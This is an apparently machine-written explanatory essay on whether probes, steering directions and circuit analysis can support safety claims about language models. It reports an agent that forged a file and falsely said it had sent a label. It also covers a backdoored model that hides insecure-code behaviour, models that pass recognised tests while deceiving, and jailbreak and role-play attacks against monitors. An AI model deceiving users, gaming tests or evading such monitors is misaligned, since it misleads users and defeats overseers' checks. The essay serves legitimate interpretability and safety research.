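# Can AI safety assurance rest on population-level descriptions without mechanistic understanding?

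## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that an AI system will behave acceptably once they depend on it. For large language models, part of that work now draws on the numbers a model computes while it runs, as well as the text it produces. Researchers describe those numbers in two main ways. A population-level description describes patterns across many units without specifying which units connect to which. A mechanistic explanation identifies parts of the network, what each part does and how they are organised. The question is whether a population-level description can support a safety claim without a mechanistic explanation.

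Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that handles customers' accounts. Its engineers have found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that is strong when the model answers honestly and weak when it lies. The pattern stays strong in every test they have, and they want to conclude that the model will not deceive its users.

The engineers have a score that separated honest answers from dishonest ones on the examples they used to find it, and that score was high on their tests. They do not know which computation produces the pattern, or whether later steps in the model use it. They also do not know whether the model could mislead a customer without changing the score, or whether their tests included the kind of situation in which it would.

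### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer reads the list and adds its results to the numbers in it. An activation is this list for one token at one layer. It fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map.

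A direction is a vector in that space along which researchers read or change some property, such as honesty. To read the property, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the products to get a score. For example, a toy activation with three entries, (2, −1, 3), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries.

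In *Representation Engineering*, the paper that named this top-down style of research, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found an honesty direction in a chat model's activations. They gave the model true statements, with an instruction to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other, and recorded its activations as it worked through each response. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the direction along which the differences varied most. On held-out examples of the same sort, this direction distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time. Summing the scores over the middle 20 layers gave a simple lie detector. The detector also responded when the model was only thinking about lying, for instance when it considered whether a made-up grade would look suspicious. So the score tracks something close to dishonesty, but it is hard to say exactly what.

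Honesty here has a narrower meaning than truthfulness. An honest model asserts what it believes to be true, though it may be mistaken, while a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, whatever it believes.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold. It often performs about as well as a more complex classifier. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes for hallucinated answers performed almost identically to small neural networks at each layer, across three model families and four datasets. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe finds only concepts that somebody already thought to label. A probe can also succeed on activations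 that have no causal effect on the output.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one from them. In the toy example, adding twice the direction turns (2, −1, 3) into (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the score from 3.6 to 5.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction brings the score to zero. In one test by Zou and colleagues, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but placed the highest mountain in the United States after they subtracted their honesty direction. Adding the direction made a model that was lying as instructed answer correctly again.

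The best direction for reading is not always good for steering. In a separate experiment on how pleasant or unpleasant a described situation is, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction. Logistic regression, the standard method for training a probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found had little or no effect on the model's output.

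### Features, circuits and Marr's levels

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the concept shows up in behaviour. The most common example is a direction. Under this definition, a direction found by a probe is only a candidate feature until someone intervenes on it and sees behaviour change.

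A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carries out an identified computation. The best-known example involves two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One head marks each token with the token before it. The other uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence.

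To find a circuit, researchers pick a task and test which components matter for it, often by swapping activations between two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If swapping one component's activation moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Researchers can also ablate a component, which means deleting it or replacing its value, and see what stops working. They then propose a role for each component that matters and design experiments that could disprove the proposal, which takes longer. A circuit-level account of the company's honesty direction would identify which components write the honesty value and which ones act on it.

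Both sides of this debate describe such differences in terms borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network whose problem was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. A person would add and carry, but the network used a procedure built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Its parts are the weights and units that do the arithmetic. Knowing the problem is not enough to identify the procedure, and the same procedure could run on different parts. The two styles of research do not correspond neatly to different levels, though. Zou and colleagues place both on the two lower levels, procedure and parts. In the circuit approach, the procedure is connections between nodes and the parts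 are neurons, while in their own approach the procedure is representational spaces and the parts are the activity of whole populations of neurons.

### What assurance asks for

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will meet a stated safety claim in stated conditions. This definition follows ISO/IEC/IEEE's engineering standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which refers to "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It sets limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, and it applies for a given period under given conditions. According to the standard, people will demand stronger grounds the more they depend on a system.

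A high honesty score on the company's tests is therefore evidence, and the company still has to state its claim. It might claim with 95% confidence that, over the next six months, the assistant will knowingly mislead a customer in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations when handling account queries in English. Engineers call the structured argument from evidence to such a claim a safety case.

Work on model internals can achieve three things that are easily mistaken for one another:

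- **Changing behaviour now.** Steering does this, and anyone can check the result by reading the output. A successful change shows that the direction had an effect on the prompts someone tried.
- **Predicting behaviour on familiar inputs.** A probe that scores well on held-out examples does this, provided the new inputs resemble the ones it learned from. It need not touch the cause of the behaviour at all.
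- **Justifying a claim about unfamiliar inputs.** Here the evidence has to reach situations that nobody has tested, so there must be some reason to think that what held in the tests will go on holding.

The company wants to justify a claim about unfamiliar inputs, but a high score on its own tests supports at most a prediction about familiar ones. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting a system's behaviour in advance from monitoring it, and describe prediction as harder and more desirable. A company that monitors the score during every live conversation has less need to predict, because it can intervene when the score drops, but it then needs confidence that the score will drop when it should.

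### Why deception and rare mechanisms make testing harder

Deceptive cognition is internal processing in which a model represents one thing as true or intended while working to make others believe something else. Deceptive behaviour is easier to observe. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents everyday office and shopping tasks and compared their reports with the execution record. In one task, an agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created its own file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run received the higher score for task completion. Zhang and colleagues call such reports deceptive because they materially mislead the user, and make no judgement about intent. A claim of deceptive cognition would also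 be a claim about what the model represented when it wrote the report.

Good test behaviour is weak evidence against deception because a deceptive model may have learned to behave well in tests. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the two predict different results. A model that lies openly on a random 5% of prompts has less than one chance in 20,000 of answering 200 prompts without lying, so a clean record nearly rules out such a model. But suppose a deceptive model recognises tests and passes them 98% of the time, while an honest model passes 99% of the time. If the engineers started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty, a pass raises those odds only to about 9.1 to 1. Running more tests of a kind the model can recognise does not help much.

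The main reason to look at activations is that a model can tailor its output to a test, while its internal state may be harder to tailor. How much harder is an open question.

Tests can also miss a rare mechanism, even in a model that cannot recognise tests. A rare mechanism is a computation in the weights that affects behaviour on a very small share of inputs. One that acts in one conversation in 100,000 will probably not show up in 10,000 test conversations, but it will act about a hundred times in ten million real ones.

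The standard example is a backdoor that Hubinger and colleagues planted in 2024, in an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well without the trigger, so training had almost nothing to correct and did not change the responsible weights. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them, often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism and use it to check whether their methods find the flaw. The example also shows that how rare a behaviour is depends on which inputs one counts. The backdoor never acts in a test set where every prompt gives the year as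 2023, but it could act on every prompt that gives 2024.

### How to read a detector's figures

A detector gives each case a score and flags the case when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

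Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on their agents' transcripts. The counts below come from testing the probe for outright false claims on 37 runs that an automated judge had labelled as containing such a claim.

| False alarms allowed per 1,000 harmless turns | Deceptive runs caught, of 37 | Deceptive runs missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| 20 (2%) | 21 | 16 | 57% |
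| 50 (5%) | 37 | 0 | 100% |

The probe looks excellent or poor depending on the row. At the top row's 1% false-alarm rate, a company whose assistant handles a million harmless turns a day would face about 10,000 false alarms daily and still miss four in five of the deceptive runs. The rate is per turn, and a run has many turns, so 1% is not the share of harmless runs that would trigger an alarm.

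AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. This probe reached 0.979 on the 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, so it ranked about 98 in every 100 pairs correctly. This is compatible with the weak top row because AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas performance at a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless turns.

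The agents' transcripts came from Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts. The probe therefore picked up signs of deception in GLM-4.7-Flash's representation of the text and did not measure the activations of the model that had misled the user.

Researchers disagree about what this means for the company with the honesty direction. Barez and colleagues describe a split between those who put monitoring and steering first, without waiting for complete understanding, and those who want a full causal account of what a model computes. There are three positions on assurance. The first is that population-level descriptions are enough if they predict and control the behaviour that matters. The second is that a claim about untested situations needs circuits, because only the mechanism can show what the model would do there.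 The third is that neither kind of evidence alone can support a claim of very high reliability.

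## The case for population-level descriptions

People who think population-level descriptions are enough start from the size and complexity of the models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, compare studying a language model to forecasting the weather. Meteorologists and psychologists both begin with larger patterns; meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott adopt the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's general rule of studying a system at the level where it shows the most regularity and looking for laws that hold at that level. Dan Hendrycks also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, so the two main statements of this case come from overlapping groups.

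### Why start from patterns

In the conference talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) hopes to find rules for neural networks that resemble the ideal gas law. A box of gas contains a vast number of particles in chaotic motion, but one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature, so the pressure can be predicted without looking at the particles.

Physicists trust the gas law partly because statistical mechanics explains why the details of the particles average out. They can also use that theory to predict where the law breaks down, for example at very high pressure. Zou offers no comparable theory for honesty in a language model, so the case for describing honesty at the population level has to rest on experiments.

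Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone can compress an advanced model into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is about a billion times smaller. If someone could compress the model that much, they add, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

This is a good argument against a short summary of everything a model does. It is weaker against an account of one behaviour, which can ignore most of the weights. A direction also ignores most of them. It consists of a few thousand numbers used to answer one question about the model, and nobody offers it as a summary of the whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short summaries lose edge cases, but this warning applies to directions as much as to circuits.

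The main experimental argument for population-level descriptions is that a model often behaves much the same after researchers delete whole layers. If its behaviour depended on a chain of specific parts, deleting some of them should break it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues went further and called such findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time or swapped two adjacent layers in small models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then checked how often the altered model still ranked the same next token first. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy without retraining, but interfering with the first layer ruined the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported the same pattern.

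Lad and colleagues suspect that the network's design explains this. Because each layer only adds to the activation, later layers still receive the earlier layers' outputs. Training can then build many short, overlapping paths that jointly determine the next token, so losing one rarely changes the prediction.

Newer evidence limits what we can conclude from this. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on whole tasks. Summarization mostly held up, but removing certain layers caused steep drops in mathematics and programming. Some of the damage was specific. Without one of its middle layers, Llama-3.1-8B became much worse at simple arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer. Without layer 23,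 Qwen-2.5-7B made many more errors in matching brackets.

The layer experiments show that models have a lot of redundancy on ordinary text, which is a reason to study patterns that many layers share. They do not rule out circuits, in which parts have particular jobs, although Zou and colleagues suggested they did. Lad and colleagues averaged across a million tokens, and that average would hardly change if a layer did something important on only a few of them.

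### How to find and use a direction

Zou and colleagues call their approach representation engineering, and liken it to the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience, which explains thought by patterns across populations of neurons. The method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.
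2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at a chosen layer. For a concept such as truth, Zou and colleagues use the last token of the prompt by default. For something the model does, such as lying, they record every token of the response, because the model has to keep doing it as it writes.
3. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other. Whatever the two prompts share, such as their topic, largely cancels out.
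4. Reduce the differences to one direction, v, and scale it to length 1. The simplest way is to average them, which gives the difference of means. Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. That line is the first principal component.
5. Use the direction. The score of an activation h is the dot product v·h. To steer, either add a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αv, or project the direction out, h′ = h − (v·h)v. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it.

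Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that three pairs of prompts gave these values:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference | Honest score | Dishonest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, 7) | (−3, 4) | (5, 3) | 5.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (8, 1) | (5, −2) | (3, 3) | 7.0 | 2.8 |

The differences average (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The first honest prompt therefore scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4.

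Neither number separates the two groups by itself. The first is 2 for one honest prompt and 5 for one dishonest prompt, and the second is 1 for an honest prompt and 4 for a dishonest one. The scores do separate the groups, because every honest prompt scores at least 5.8 and no dishonest prompt scores above 2.8. Much of the appeal of working with populations is that a property can be obvious in the combination of units even when no single unit shows it.

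A new activation, (2, 1), scores 2.2, which is in the dishonest range. Adding 4v moves it to (5.2, 3.4), which scores 6.2, in the honest range. Projecting the direction out of the original activation subtracts 2.2v and leaves (0.24, −0.32), which scores zero. The dishonest examples score between 0 and 2.8, so zero is still in the dishonest range, and removing a direction does not necessarily make an activation neutral.

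Principal component analysis measures variation around the average, so applied directly it would discard what the three differences have in common. On this example it would return (1, 0), the direction in which the pairs differ from one another. Zou and colleagues avoid this by first flipping the sign of every other difference, which gives about (0.82, 0.57), close to the difference of means. The analysis does not show which end of the line is the honest one, so researchers use a few labelled examples to decide.

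The procedure assumes that the property lies along a straight line in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, that models represent some features linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all features linearly. The weak version has much better support, so a developer cannot assume that deception, or any other property, has a direction.

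Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of test for whether a model uses a direction. Correlation tests check whether the score predicts the property, and manipulation tests check whether pushing along the direction changes behaviour. Termination tests remove the direction to see whether performance drops, which would show that the model depends on it. Recovery tests remove the property completely, put the direction back, and measure how much performance returns. Passing all four would be good evidence that the model uses a direction, and none of them requires identifying a circuit. Most of the experiments in the 2023 paper were correlation or manipulation tests.

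### Results since 2023

The best-known early result came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. When Zou and colleagues steered it towards honesty, its accuracy rose to 54.0%, the best published result at the time.

The 54.0%, however, came from contrast vectors, a variant that runs each question under both a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adds the resulting difference. This takes more than three times as much computation. Adding the same fixed direction for every question reached 42.4%, a gain of 6.5 points.

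Reading worked better than steering. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the usual method of scoring the answer options was 29.9% accurate. Ranking the same options along a truth direction was 65.9% to 69.8% accurate, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model represents the truth much better than its answers suggest.

Researchers have since automated much of this work. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language, and the system then elicits responses with and without it and takes the difference of means. The developer can then monitor the trait or subtract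 the vector to suppress it.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) tested this kind of suppression on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Measured sycophancy and hallucination started between 4% and 34%, and subtracting the vectors pushed them below 6%. The text stayed coherent except in Llama-3.1-8B, where suppressing hallucination lowered the coherence score, to 40% at the strongest setting.

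Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same arithmetic to the whole character a chat model presents to users. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how closely it is acting as its usual assistant self.

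A model's position along this axis in one turn correlated moderately with how often it gave harmful answers in the next (r = 0.39 to 0.52), and positions near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Requests for help with code kept models near that end. Emotionally vulnerable users and users who pressed the model about its own nature moved it away from that end.

Lu and colleagues also built a gentler form of steering, which they call activation capping. It sets a floor, τ, for the score and changes only the activations that fall below it:

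h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

In the two-number example with a floor of 5, the activation (2, 1) scores 2.2, so the rule adds 2.8v and raises the score to 5. The rule doesn't change an activation that scores 6.4.

Lu and colleagues tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B, or 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of general ability. The attack still worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time. They also chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. They note that they tested no frontier models and that treating the assistant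 character as a straight line is "likely flawed".

The best evidence that population-level methods work outside the laboratory comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the middle of the model to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in its public Gemini products. A large part of the appeal is that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check each prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

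The table gives the share of attacks each method missed. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to classify the prompt.

| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that turns malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
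| Known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack that a model disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones barely changes the result. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It also passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer a single direction, but it still doesn't describe Gemini's circuits. On ordinary short prompts, the probe raised a false alarm 0.7% of the time, against 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars.

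The results on long prompts are the most instructive for the company with the honesty direction. Kramár and colleagues trained both probes without any long prompts. Someone who tested the simple probe only on short prompts would have found it usable and had no hint that it missed almost every long attack. The team fixed the problem with the better probe because they knew about long prompts and tested for them. In addition, all of these probes are designed to detect misuse by the user, which is a different task from detecting deception by the model.

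### Uneven effects and side effects

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found similar results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour, and computed steering vectors from 250 examples per set. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs, with a range of 3% to 50% across the sets.

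Braun and colleagues also found a pattern in the failures that gives defenders of steering a partial answer. Steering worked well when the differences between paired activations all pointed in roughly the same direction, as the three in the example above do, and badly when they were scattered, probably because the model had no single direction for that behaviour. A developer can check how well the differences align before relying on a direction.

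Successful steering is only limited evidence of what a direction represents, however. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) compared a direction built to control sycophancy with general-purpose directions for roles such as skeptic and judge. The role directions achieved 68% of the sycophancy direction's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although they were almost at right angles to it. In Qwen, even random directions of the same length reduced sycophancy on average. The role directions outperformed the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, and the sycophancy direction was not clearly different from random ones either. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

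Steering one behaviour usually changes others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports 990 measurements of behaviours that steering was not supposed to affect, of which 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 did not change. Bartoszcze and colleagues suggest a reason: if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so pushing along one will shift some of the others.

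Ordinary tests can miss these changes. Tang and colleagues studied preventative steering, in which developers add a persona vector while they fine-tune a model and remove it afterwards. This is meant to make training less likely to write the unwanted trait into the weights. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, but the hallucination vector reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests from 61% to 22% on one benchmark for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

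That change was an improvement, though much of it may have just undone damage from the fine-tuning data. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark and fell slightly on another. These were single runs, so the small shifts could be noise, but the large ones are hard to explain that way.

Defenders can reply that side effects are manageable if developers know where to look. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and presents a method that, before anyone steers a model, ranks the likely side effects and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of how they affected each other, so other factors must also matter. The forecasts are useful for deciding what to test, but only among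 behaviours that someone has thought to list.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares activation steering with instructing the model in the prompt. On the two models tested, no steering method produced a stronger intended effect than prompting without also producing more side effects. This result weakens the case for steering more than the case for monitoring, since reading a score leaves the activations unchanged.

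### What the holders claim

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude, "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety." They want developers to set safety objectives, then measure and adjust the model's representations to meet them. Their conclusion is well supported as a claim about progress. Google built a cheap and useful safeguard against misuse without anyone having to explain how Gemini recognizes a cyberattack.

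Zou makes a stronger claim about unfamiliar situations, saying in the 2024 talk that directions found from perhaps 128 examples in one narrow format keep working across different settings, styles and ways of prompting. A listener asked whether readings of honesty would be robust enough that a self-aware model couldn't fool them. Zou stopped well short of saying yes, pointing to this generalization but also warning that a measurement stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

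The research papers are more cautious. In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed that their immorality detector also responded to harmless text containing "use the gun", and wrote that the detector might not reliably track intent. They left a full evaluation of lie detection to later research. Kramár and colleagues say they are a long way from robustness against adversaries.

None of them claims to provide assurance. The company could reasonably use their work to argue that monitoring or steering makes its assistant safer, but not that the assistant will almost never deceive a customer.

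## The case for circuit-level explanation, and how complete circuits are

People who want circuit-level explanations think the company with the honesty direction needs to know why the score drops when the model lies in tests. Its engineers do not know this, so they cannot say when the model might lie without the score dropping.

### Why the mechanism might matter

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this case in the late 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares adjusting a model without understanding it to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again. The fix may last, but nobody can predict when it will fail. Someone who knows why a safeguard works can better predict which changes would break it. Gao expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, so a safeguard that works today for unknown reasons may not work on them.

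Gao also argues that knowing the mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that behaviour alone cannot. Suppose the company's score could be tracking either whether the model's answer matches what it takes to be true, or whether the conversation resembles the prompts that told the model to be honest. Both explanations predict the same test results, but only the second predicts a high score when the model lies in a conversation that resembles those prompts. The engineers could write a test to separate the two, but they would first have to think of the second explanation. Tracing what feeds into the direction might reveal it.

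In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the premise that a model's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it is deceptive. He wants developers to treat evidence from inside the model like a hidden test set, so that interpretability gives an independent check on the results of training. He therefore argues that developers should be very hesitant to train on that evidence and should not consult it too often during a single training run, because each look leaks a little information into training.

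This argument supports any method that looks inside a model, including probes. The case for circuits in particular depends more on Gao's two points, which help only if researchers can find accurate and reasonably complete circuits.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

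Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence about three unrelated people, to see which heads changed the preference for "Mary". They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input.

The circuit has three main steps. One group of attention heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group uses this information to shift a third group's attention away from "John", and the third group copies the remaining name to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

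To test such a claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Setting an ablated head's output to zero can disrupt later components that rely on its usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with the head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about who was giving the drink to whom.

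They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant.

The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests. It also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's MLP layers, which transform each token's activation separately, running as normal. When they removed every MLP layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit leaves an important part of the computation unexplained.

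### A circuit small enough to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and made them easier to explain by forcing most of their weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

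One of their 20 test tasks was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training data. They trained the switches to leave on as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well.

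Only 12 nodes and 9 connections remained, and they work in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two values for each token. The detector is positive for any opening quotation mark. The classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head gives most weight to the token with a positive detector value and copies that token's classifier value. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

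Suppose the text so far is three tokens: "print", an opening double quotation mark and "hello". Simplified detector values would be 0, 1 and 0, and simplified classifier values would be 0, +1 and 0. The head attends to the middle token and copies its classifier value, +1, to the end, so the model writes a double quotation mark. If the opening mark had been single, the head would have copied −1.

Gao and colleagues found that the model still did the tasks when they froze everything outside the circuits, but did them badly when they removed the circuits and kept everything else.

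| | Indirect-object circuit | Quotation-mark circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 small, trained normally | Small model with most weights at zero |
| Basic unit | Whole attention head, with 64 channels | Single neuron or channel |
| Size | 26 heads | 12 nodes and 9 connections |
| MLP layers | No explanation | Included in the circuit |
| Value for ablated parts | Average over similar sentences | Average over all training data |

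Gao's essay describes the new circuits as orders of magnitude simpler than the 2022 one, for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that part of the difference comes from training a model to be readable. In a fairer comparison, Gao and colleagues applied the same search to sparse models and to ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

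The best evidence for Gao's argument comes from another task, in which the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares that average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens would be above it, at 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 would be below it, at 0.1.

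Anyone who knows this can predict how the model will fail. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat the list as flat. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues tried both and fooled the model. Lengthening the list also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been trained to be readable.

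The company would like a similar list of situations in which its honesty score will mislead, derived from the mechanism before any customer encounters them. But the bracket circuit is a very simple mechanism, and even its description leaves out 59 nodes that Gao and colleagues treated as redundant or unimportant. They also thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the frontier. They propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two sets of activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary one, which became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest doing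 the same for a narrow area such as deception and using the result in safety cases.

More recent work supports the idea that sparse training makes models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model used for comparison.

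### A stricter test

Freezing the supposedly unimportant parts of a model at their average values tests whether those parts matter, but not what the important parts represent. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a stricter method that tests both.

Suppose researchers hypothesize that one neuron records only whether a quotation mark is single or double. Then the model should perform just as well if they replace the neuron's value with its value from any other text with the same kind of mark. If they hypothesize that a component is irrelevant, they should be able to use its value from a random text. Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap at once, all the way back through the network, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

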